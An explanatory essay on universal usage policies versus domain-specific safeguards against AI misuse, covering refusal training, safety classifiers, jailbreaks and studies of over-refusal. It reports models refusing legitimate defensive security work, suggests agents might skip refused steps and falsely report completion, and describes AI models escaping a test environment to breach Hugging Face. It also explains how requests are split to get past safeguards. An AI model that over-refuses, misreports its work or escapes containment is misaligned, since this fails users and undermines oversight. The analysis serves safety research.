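# Universal Safety Policies and Domain-Specific Safeguards against AI Misuse

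## What is a universal safety policy, and what is a domain-specific safeguard?

AI misuse means a person using an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malicious software, run a fraud or plan an attack with a pathogen. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, try to prevent it in two ways. A universal safety policy, or blanket guardrail, is one set of rules on harmful requests that covers every user and every subject. A domain-specific safeguard is a protection that a developer designs for a single area of harm, typically one where the worst case is very bad, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the two together, which makes it hard to tell what either would achieve alone. Much of the argument about them is over what each adds to the other.

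### One request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose a user pastes forty lines of code into a chatbot and asks it to explain the security flaw in them. The request is dual-use, meaning the same answer can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The programmer who maintains the code needs the explanation to fix the flaw, but an intruder would need it to break in, and the code doesn't show which of them is asking.

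The developer has already written rules for this case. At the core of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are its "Universal Usage Standards", a list of prohibitions for all users and all uses, ranging from weapons and malware to spam, election interference and sexually explicit writing. Users may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation, but they may do security research on systems they own or within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain a shorter rule against the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", and OpenAI has described its rules since October 2025 as a universal set across its products and services. Both sets are plainly general, though not quite universal, since OpenAI grants particular partners case-by-case exceptions and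 Anthropic tailors some restrictions for government customers. A rule based on authorisation is awkward to apply because authorisation is a fact about the user and a third party, which the chat alone cannot establish.

The next layer is the model itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests its policy forbids. This layer is also general, because the same model answers questions on code, chemistry and tax law. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes how the company wants its mainline, general-access models to behave. Anthropic concedes that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A well-trained model should explain the flaw in the forty lines and suggest a repair, but decline if the user comes back for a working attack on a named company's server.

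The first domain-specific layer is the safety classifier, a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a response. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each to detect one type of harm. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, and a question about a software flaw can fall into any of them. The categories differ partly in uplift, which is how much using the AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

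| What the user wants | Anthropic's category | What the classifiers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An account of a historical flaw, or a fix for a known one | Benign | Let it through, apart from mistakes |
| A flaw that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Let many requests through, block a large fraction |
| A flaw that other widely available models miss, or a working exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
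| Ransomware or other malware | Prohibited | Block |

Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, do high-risk dual-use work every day. According to Anthropic, context separates them from criminals, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company therefore blocks the whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. It also blocks much of the low-risk category as a "safety margin" against letting something worse through. This leads to false refusals, in which legitimate requests are refused or blocked. OpenAI has also warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, may flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

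A developer can loosen a domain safeguard for one person and leave everything else in place. Trusted access schemes give verified users help that the developer blocks for the general public. One such scheme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, adjusts only the cyber safeguards, while the biology safeguards and the *Usage Policy* still apply in full.

Account monitoring covers what a user does over time, whereas the earlier layers each cover a single message or conversation. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then checks the summaries for patterns that appear only in aggregate. For example, two hundred explanations of flaws in the same hospital group's software would be a warning sign, even though one explanation means little. Monitoring is partly universal and partly domain-specific, because the method could work for any subject, but Anthropic says it applies it to harmful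 cyber use and computer use (the model operating a computer on its own).

The last step, enforcement, is general again. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. It says that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, which is fair given the safety margin. Anthropic can also act without proof of intent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying the *New York Times*, describes several users whom Anthropic cut off because their activity looked close to bioweapons work, though the company did not know whether they were trying to make a pathogen.

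OpenAI arranges its safeguards in much the same way. Its account of preparing Astra for release lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse. OpenAI uses a similar sequence for subjects with little technical content, such as violence. It trains ChatGPT to distinguish fiction, history and politics from real-world planning, also runs detection, and acts against users who break the rules.

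Unlike universal policies, domain-specific safeguards expand as models become more capable in the domain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links stronger cyber protections to Astra becoming the company's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By contrast, the universal rule against breaking into other people's systems applies whichever model the user picks.

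Almost all of this depends on the model running on the developer's computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that basic techniques cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and that users can disable the other safeguard components.

### How a written rule becomes behaviour

A usage policy is written for customers, and its existence does not make a model follow it. Developers first turn the rules into examples. In the basic method, which Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* described for policymakers in the GPT-4 era, the developer trains an existing model further on sample requests with suitable replies, and people or other models score its answers for appropriateness. Models trained this way were already known to refuse some harmless requests as well.

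OpenAI's later method, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes for GPT-5, has more steps. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe. The developers attach the specification to the prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A second model, the judge, also has the specification and removes examples with unsafe answers. The developers then delete the specification from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the rule without being shown it.

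The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to further prompts, graders score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The graders see the prompt and the final answer, but not a person. So in use, too, the model works from the conversation, and its only information about a user's job, permission or purpose is what somebody has included in it. The model can't tell a penetration tester from an impostor who types the same words.

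### From refusal to partial answers

For some years OpenAI trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it. Under its older rules on wrongdoing, models were to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for it, or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues show why this approach is brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, the same technical question about fireworks in two wordings. The model refused the version that sounded more suspicious and answered the neutral one in full. Its decision depended on the asker's apparent motive and too little on what the answer would contain.

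The replacement, safe-completion, evaluates the model's answer. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly, to give high-level, non-operational answers where the policy restricts content without banning it, and to offer a reason and some alternatives when it refuses. A response crosses the threshold if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A general account of how car thieves work falls below that threshold, while step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting for a theft fall above it. Stated intent still matters, so the model should politely refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt somebody, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

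The scoring is simple. One grader gives the answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

r = h × s

If the request about the flaw became a demand for a working exploit, the complete exploit might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0 (all scores here are invented). A curt refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. An answer that explains the type of flaw, why it is dangerous and how to patch it might get 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so training pushes the model toward that kind of answer. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. Indirect helpfulness also counts, so a refusal with a good explanation gets some reward.

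On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, graded by a model, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in their safety training. This pair also showed the safety gain on dual-use prompts. Safety on malicious prompts stayed about level overall, with a small loss on those that sought illicit help, while helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The helpfulness gain slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that learns to add advice to its refusals must score higher.

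On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the matched pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who compared answers on illicit topics without seeing OpenAI's policy also preferred the safe-completion approach. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time.

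All of this evidence comes from OpenAI testing its own model on a sample of ordinary traffic. It is decent evidence of how the model treats everyday ChatGPT users, but weak evidence of how it handles someone who has read the refusal and is trying to get around it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for going beyond bare refusals that adds explanation and constructive alternatives without changing what the model refuses.

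### Four kinds of user

The effect of a refusal depends on the user's persistence, skill and resources. A casual asker tries once, out of curiosity or a passing bad mood, and gives up. A persistent amateur keeps rewording the request but has little money and little training in the harmful field. A skilled criminal knows the field, owns working tools and mostly wants to save time. A well-resourced group, such as a state agency or a large criminal organisation, can put staff on the problem for months. The last three are determined users, meaning people who keep trying after a refusal.

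A determined user looks for a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its policy forbids. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests to the same model, so the attacker need not start again with each question. Developers search for both through red teaming, authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure or improve it. According to ITPro, OpenAI wants its red teamers to behave like "a determined and well-resourced adversary". Because such tests simulate highly capable attackers, they do not show how far an amateur would get, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

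Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks scores expertise in attacking computers separately from expertise in handling language models. An experienced hacker may be bad at prompting a chatbot, and a hobbyist who collects jailbreaks may not know how to use the answers.

The four users also differ in uplift. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. An expert already knows more and so has less to gain from the same help. But an answer that does speed up an expert is more alarming, and Anthropic reserves its top capability-gain score for that case.

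Marginal risk applies the same comparison to the whole system. It is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. If a jailbroken model had uncovered the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes nothing else could, that would have been serious. The same output today scores zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

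### Three meanings of "sufficient"

People who disagree about whether safeguards are sufficient often disagree about what "sufficient" means. On the strictest reading, a safeguard is sufficient if it stops all misuse. Critics use this reading when they treat a new jailbreak as proof that a policy is worthless. By that standard, current safeguards are insufficient, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. Some people who want more protection also use the strict reading. Clifford argues that once a single misuse of a model could be catastrophic, it may be right to hold the model back until its safeguards are more reliable.

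Developers and government testers mostly judge a safeguard by whether it lowers risk to an accepted level. In a report on its own safeguards, Anthropic expects the threat actors it has in mind to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and it chooses its measures to meet a set standard. On that view, a few leaked answers are tolerable if attackers cannot get the whole course of instruction, which is why the company worries most about universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute also accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse. It values them for the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming cheap and widely available. The weakness of this approach is that developers can set the accepted level themselves, as OpenAI does when it measures Astra against its own framework.

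In the third sense, a safeguard is sufficient if its safety benefit outweighs the burden it imposes. The critics have a stronger case here. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude had blocked security researchers in the middle of legitimate work, and one of them, Tim Becker, argued that real attackers use models they host themselves. If he is right, the block hinders defenders without hindering attackers. Clifford called for caution about stronger models, but allowed in the same piece that some safeguards of the GPT-4 era might not have been worth the burden on users. These positions are consistent because the burden worth accepting depends on how bad the worst case is, and the worst case is far worse for a pathogen than for a spam email.

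Whether a safeguard counts as good depends on which meaning is used. Fable 5's safety margin fails under the first meaning if one determined user gets through. It looks prudent under the second, because a wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests. Judging it under the third would require comparing the amount of defensive work it stops with the attacks it prevents.

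## Why do critics say blanket refusals buy little safety?

Weighing the attacks that a refusal prevents against the legitimate work it stops takes four quantities. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm. An answer raises such a person's chance of success by Δ, measured against the best help they could find elsewhere, and a success does harm *H*. Each of the other askers loses a benefit *B* if the model declines. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

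p × Δ × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one asker in 10,000 means harm, an answer raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, and a success does $10 million of damage. A refusal then prevents $10 of expected harm per request. If it also costs each legitimate asker $20 of working time, refusing is a bad rule. If a success did $10 billion of damage instead, a refusal would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, and the $20 would hardly matter. Someone can therefore consistently oppose refusing requests about code and support refusing requests about pathogens.

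Critics of blanket refusals mostly argue that the left side is smaller than developers assume and the right side larger.

### The model lacks the context

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, clearly states the argument from context. Its main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a harmful link or attachment. In Narayanan and Kapoor's small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on something, as real colleagues do every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model, so a developer who wanted a model never to write phishing emails would have to stop it writing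 emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. Even a model that refused to write anything false would be useful for disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

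*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer 2025 essay by the same two writers, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that solving this problem by giving the model more information about the user would make people less safe. To judge intentions, a model would need extensive access to personal data. That would break the security principle of least privilege (a system should have only the access its job requires) and create a new target for data theft. The writers would rather put defences at the points attacks target, in email scanners, browser protections and the screening of orders for biological materials.

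The argument shows that refusals are imprecise, but not that they are useless. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "to be sure" a model couldn't assist bioterrorists, it would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering. Certainty is the strictest of the three readings of "sufficient". A developer who only wants to lower the risk can have the model refuse recognisably dangerous requests and answer the rest.

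Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to its rule, alongside child sexual abuse material, which is wrong regardless of how it is used. A reader pointed out that a model lacks information about whether the person pictured consented, so it could refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. In a correction, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that many developers do refuse all nudes and that this is a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the relevant context in both cases, so the missing context doesn't settle whether to refuse. The cases differ in *B* because the world loses little without AI-generated nudes and a good deal without AI-written emails.

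*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. By 2025 the two sides' positions were fairly close. In their longer essay, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training models to refuse can create "friction against casual threat actors", which is roughly the benefit a defender of universal policies would claim.

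### Harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Another argument is that a person can reach a harmful result by combining answers that are each harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt made this argument early, in 2024. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) call this request segmentation in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They consider it a demonstrated problem, citing GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which requests that each contributed little added up to a serious offensive capability.

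In the inequality, Δ is close to zero for each individual request, so judging requests one at a time gives the right answer each time and still lets the attack through. Stricter rules don't help much, because the parts of the attack are ordinary questions, and a model that refused them would have to refuse everyone else who asks them. Linder and colleagues, who are designing rules for single requests, call such rules necessary but not sufficient.

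Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer the best reply to their argument, which is to judge the account rather than each query alone. An investigator who reviews an account afterward may have hundreds of queries to examine, and sometimes also the finished attack, such as a disinformation campaign already running on social media. They think this is a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, and they add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter people. Anthropic does something similar when it looks for patterns across summaries of many interactions.

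Dividing up a task also takes skill, because somebody has to know what the parts are and how to put them together. A skilled criminal is more likely to know this than a persistent amateur, so splitting weakens refusals mostly against people who have less need of the model. On the other hand, a provider can review only its own logs, and only after the model has given some of the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to tell how well monitoring worked.

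### The same help may be available elsewhere

The third argument is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a refused user can get the same answer from a search engine in five minutes, that risk is nearly zero and the refusal only annoys people. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and others turned this idea into a framework for judging the release of open-weight models. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise it, an assessor compares a model with existing models and non-AI tools, and accounts for existing defences. The group found that open models pose a low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection and a substantial one in non-consensual intimate imagery.

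The reasoning is sound, but its conclusions go out of date. Two years after that low rating for cybersecurity, Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and thinks attackers currently have the advantage. In biology, the 2024 essay held that the information a terrorist could get from a language model was readily available on the internet. But in the UK AI Security Institute's study of laboratory protocols, non-experts did much better with frontier models than with the internet alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that producing a pathogen takes much more than a written protocol. Still, whether help is available elsewhere is an empirical question that has to be tested again for every subject and every generation of models.

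Critics also point out that a user whom ChatGPT refuses can run a downloadable model instead, since these trail the best hosted models by only months. Rescorla concludes that guardrails are "modestly effective for hosted models" and that policymakers should concentrate on the damage downstream. He also notes that an attacker who switches to a downloadable model must supply the computing power and accept slightly worse results.

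In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restricting AI models gains a few months at most, the urgent task is to build resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and recover from harm. They are writing about government restrictions, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems being tested, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence.

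A delay of a few months may still be useful, which is the idea behind the adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have so far done little about it. They mean this as a criticism of governments, but it also supports refusals, because a weak barrier at the model is more useful when nobody has built the barriers downstream.

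### What refusals cost defenders

Blanket refusals are harder to justify if they also block legitimate work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this harm in cybersecurity in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Their material came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They collected 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one reply, from three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Because the competition is sanctioned and the students were defending, Campbell and colleagues treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

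The models refused 291 times, or 12.2% of the total. The rate varied a great deal between groups of requests.

| Requests | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
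| About log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |

Requests that contained attack vocabulary, defined as any of eleven words including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. This ratio combines the effect of the word with the effect of the task. Although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, they are different requests from real students, and a student who writes "exploit" is probably more often asking about something close to an attack.

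The study's follow-up analysis suggests that single words matter less than the headline ratio implies. It used classifiers trained to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored each by how reliably it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a sign of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, and defenders make such requests routinely. A classifier given only the task category scored 0.569, probably because the categories with startling refusal rates contain few requests.

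The oddest result is that models refused students more often when they mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the work was for the competition. When Campbell and colleagues had these signs of authorisation removed from the requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often claim permission. That lesson would be reasonable if impostors volunteer such claims more often than real defenders do, but nobody has measured this. The study also defined authorisation loosely, counting phrases like "our network". Its most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate when attack vocabulary and authorisation appeared together, is based on only about ten exchanges, judging by the reported percentages.

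The study's method of identifying refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched each reply for stock phrases and counted it as a refusal if any of them appeared. Some of the phrases, such as "I'm unable to", are clear signs of refusal, but a helpful expert explaining a piece of malware would use others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". The method was therefore likely to overcount refusals in the subjects where the study reports the most.

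Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked half of them as refusals, and the researchers marked 35%. The two agreed on 80% of replies, so about 35 of the 100 replies the program marked were not refusals, and it missed about five that were. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that isn't quite right for the overall rate. In the full set, unmarked replies far outnumber marked ones, so if one in twenty of the unmarked replies is a missed refusal, the missed refusals roughly cancel out the false alarms and the total stays near 12%. The errors can't be assumed to cancel out in the figures on hardening and malware analysis.

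The setting was also unusual, since the models all date from 2024 and the users were students working under live attack. At least one of them wanted a password-guessing tool for training competitors, which a sensible policy might well treat with care. Campbell and colleagues set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so the study doesn't establish that refusals harmed any team. It is good evidence that trained refusals stopped some legitimate defensive work in 2024, and did so unevenly, but poor evidence for any particular refusal rate today.

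Campbell and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse with autonomous agents. A student who is refused can reword the question or do the job by hand, but an agent cleaning up after an intrusion may skip the refused step and report that it has finished. The study did not test this, since it covered only single exchanges with people.

### A refusal during a real breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into the problem while responding to a security breach. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder's log contained more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company wanted language models to use it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

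Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the analysis involved sending them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure didn't name the providers. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

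Hugging Face calls this an asymmetry because usage policies bound the defender but not the attacker. It advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. It also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Critics have cited the case less cautiously. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment while trying to solve a cybersecurity benchmark. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The episode shows a safeguard obstructing a defender, but it is not evidence of whether criminals get around safeguards easily.

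Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Forlini's account establishes whether the models' general refusal training or a separate cyber classifier blocked the requests. Since Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable that block whole categories of cyber work, the case may count against a domain-specific safeguard more than against a universal policy.

Hugging Face lost some time but found a substitute. It was unusually well placed to do so because its business is AI models and it has the staff and hardware to run a large one. A hospital would have had more trouble. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues more broadly that more guardrails, and the practice of passing cyber questions to weaker models, hold back start-ups, ordinary companies and independent researchers who might otherwise build new defences.

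### Judging the content instead of the purpose

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, an AI security company, propose that a model that can't verify a user's purpose could stop trying to. They gave three frontier models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. A policy that reacts to the introduction turns away honest people who explain themselves badly and helps dishonest people who explain themselves well.

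Linder and colleagues propose that developers rate the technical substance of a request on five properties and ignore the stated purpose. They developed the properties with security practitioners, who wrote and labelled a collection of requests. The team then looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but deserved different treatment, and revised the definitions until the ratings distinguished them.

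In one of their examples, a user gives the model credentials for a company's cloud account. The user asks it to find stored files whose names suggest passwords or keys, download them, and then clear the last day's activity logs.

| Property | What the rater judges | Rating of this request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful: it would do the core work of the theft |
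| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve someone's security | Limited without more context |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Low |

The developer chooses how to turn ratings into decisions. The strictest sample policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The cloud request meets neither condition, so the model would refuse it whether the user claimed to be an auditor or a thief. Looser policies use all five ratings. In the contribution rating, asking a model to scan your code for common flaws counts as minimal, asking it to write an exploit for what it finds counts as meaningful, and asking it to also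 find targets and run the exploit counts as near-full automation.

Technical complexity affects both sides of the decision. An expert answer gives an unskilled attacker more uplift, but it also gives an understaffed defender something they couldn't have produced alone. The framework otherwise measures offensive and defensive value differently. Offensive value depends on what one answer could do for one attacker, since a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while defensive value is the sum of small benefits to all the legitimate people who ask. This is close to the inequality at the start of the section, with expected frequency as a rough guide to *p*.

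The ratings can separate requests that older classifications lump together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software load automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on networking equipment. Three standard frameworks for describing attacks put both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as lower in risk, simpler and more common among legitimate users, because administrators do this constantly. But they rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so the strictest sample policy would refuse both. Which requests are refused depends largely on the developer's thresholds, which the framework doesn't specify.

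It also disagrees with *Defensive Refusal Bias* about the remedy. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and to treat authorisation as a central part of the decision. Linder and colleagues think that a request's text can't reliably reveal intent. The evidence so far favours Linder and colleagues, at least for a model that has only the conversation to go on, because anyone can claim to be authorised.

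Their framework also has gaps, most of which they acknowledge. Human experts produced the ratings, but a deployed system would need a classifier to produce them automatically. The experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks require, and their estimates of how often defenders make a request depended on where they had worked. The framework rates each request in isolation, so it can miss a harmful task split across several requests. Nobody has yet trained a model on the framework and measured whether false refusals fell.

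### Fewer false refusals under the same policy

Defenders of universal policies can accept most of this evidence and still support them, because a false refusal is often a mistake in applying a rule, and developers can correct such mistakes without dropping the rule.

The students' requests offer some support. When Campbell and colleagues removed the signs of authorisation, the models no longer refused more than a third of the requests they had refused before, although the technical task was the same. Some of that may be chance, since models don't always answer the same prompt the same way. The rest came from how the models interpreted the wording, and no written policy instructed them to treat an honest explanation as a bad sign.

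OpenAI's safe-completion training is better evidence that blanket refusals add little safety, because Yuan and colleagues tested the claim directly by comparing a matched pair of models. On requests related to biological risk, training the model to give partial answers made it more helpful and no less safe, at least in OpenAI's own test.

The competition data can't show which models best distinguish defenders from attackers, because they contain no harmful requests. Llama refused a third as often as Claude, which might mean that it made this distinction better or only that it refused less of everything. Campbell and colleagues call for evaluations that measure both how often models refuse defenders and how often they help attackers. They also suggest training models on their own past over-refusals and giving them more of the conversation as context, but they tested neither.

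Partial answers also have a limit, as Hugging Face's emergency shows. A programmer who wants to understand a flaw can do a lot with a general explanation and a patch. But an incident responder needs to know exactly what the intruder ran, on which machine and with whose password, so a safe summary of how such attacks usually work would have been no use to Hugging Face. For such work, Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, in which users who verify their identity can get help that anonymous users can't.

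## What does a safeguard built for one domain add?

Refusal training has to cover every subject, and people who collect jailbreaks have had years to learn its weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured what a filter for a single subject adds. They tested 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone, and 95% with added classifiers that look only for chemical-weapons material.

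The 14% comes from a harsh test of refusal training, because the team kept only attempts that worked on a model with no safety training and took many of the techniques from published work on jailbreaks. It doesn't measure how often Claude would refuse a casual user who asks plainly. But the domain filter provided nearly all the protection against known jailbreaks.

### From written rules to a filter

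Anthropic builds the filter from a short document in plain English, which it calls a constitution and which is separate from *Claude's constitution*. One part lists what to block. For chemical weapons, the list covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on their sale.

The other part lists what the filter should let through. Much of it is ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, medicines, batteries and school experiments. It also includes ransomware, phishing and hacking into hospitals. Anthropic doesn't approve of these, but it wants this filter to ignore them because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The model's general refusal training or some other safeguard has to stop those requests.

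Next, a language model trained to be helpful without regard to safety writes thousands of questions and answers for each category on both lists. Anthropic discards any refusals, then makes more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds harmless conversations from contractors and trains two smaller language models on the collection. One, the input classifier, checks what the user sends. The other, the output classifier, scores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the reply if the score gets too high.

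Harmful material can appear in a reply before it is cut off. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts.

The list of harmless subjects improved safety as well as convenience. Classifiers trained without it caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues think the harmless examples help a classifier find the boundary, so it can be strict about harmful content without also blocking harmless content. Written rules also make the filter fairly quick to change, since Anthropic can edit a category, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

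### What the filter cost

The chemical-weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 conversations from ordinary Claude traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

The 19 are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. In a sample of 1,000 everyday chats about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from a standard exam-style test, but 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions. The filter therefore barely affects most people but is a considerable obstacle for working chemists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that part of the problem is the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

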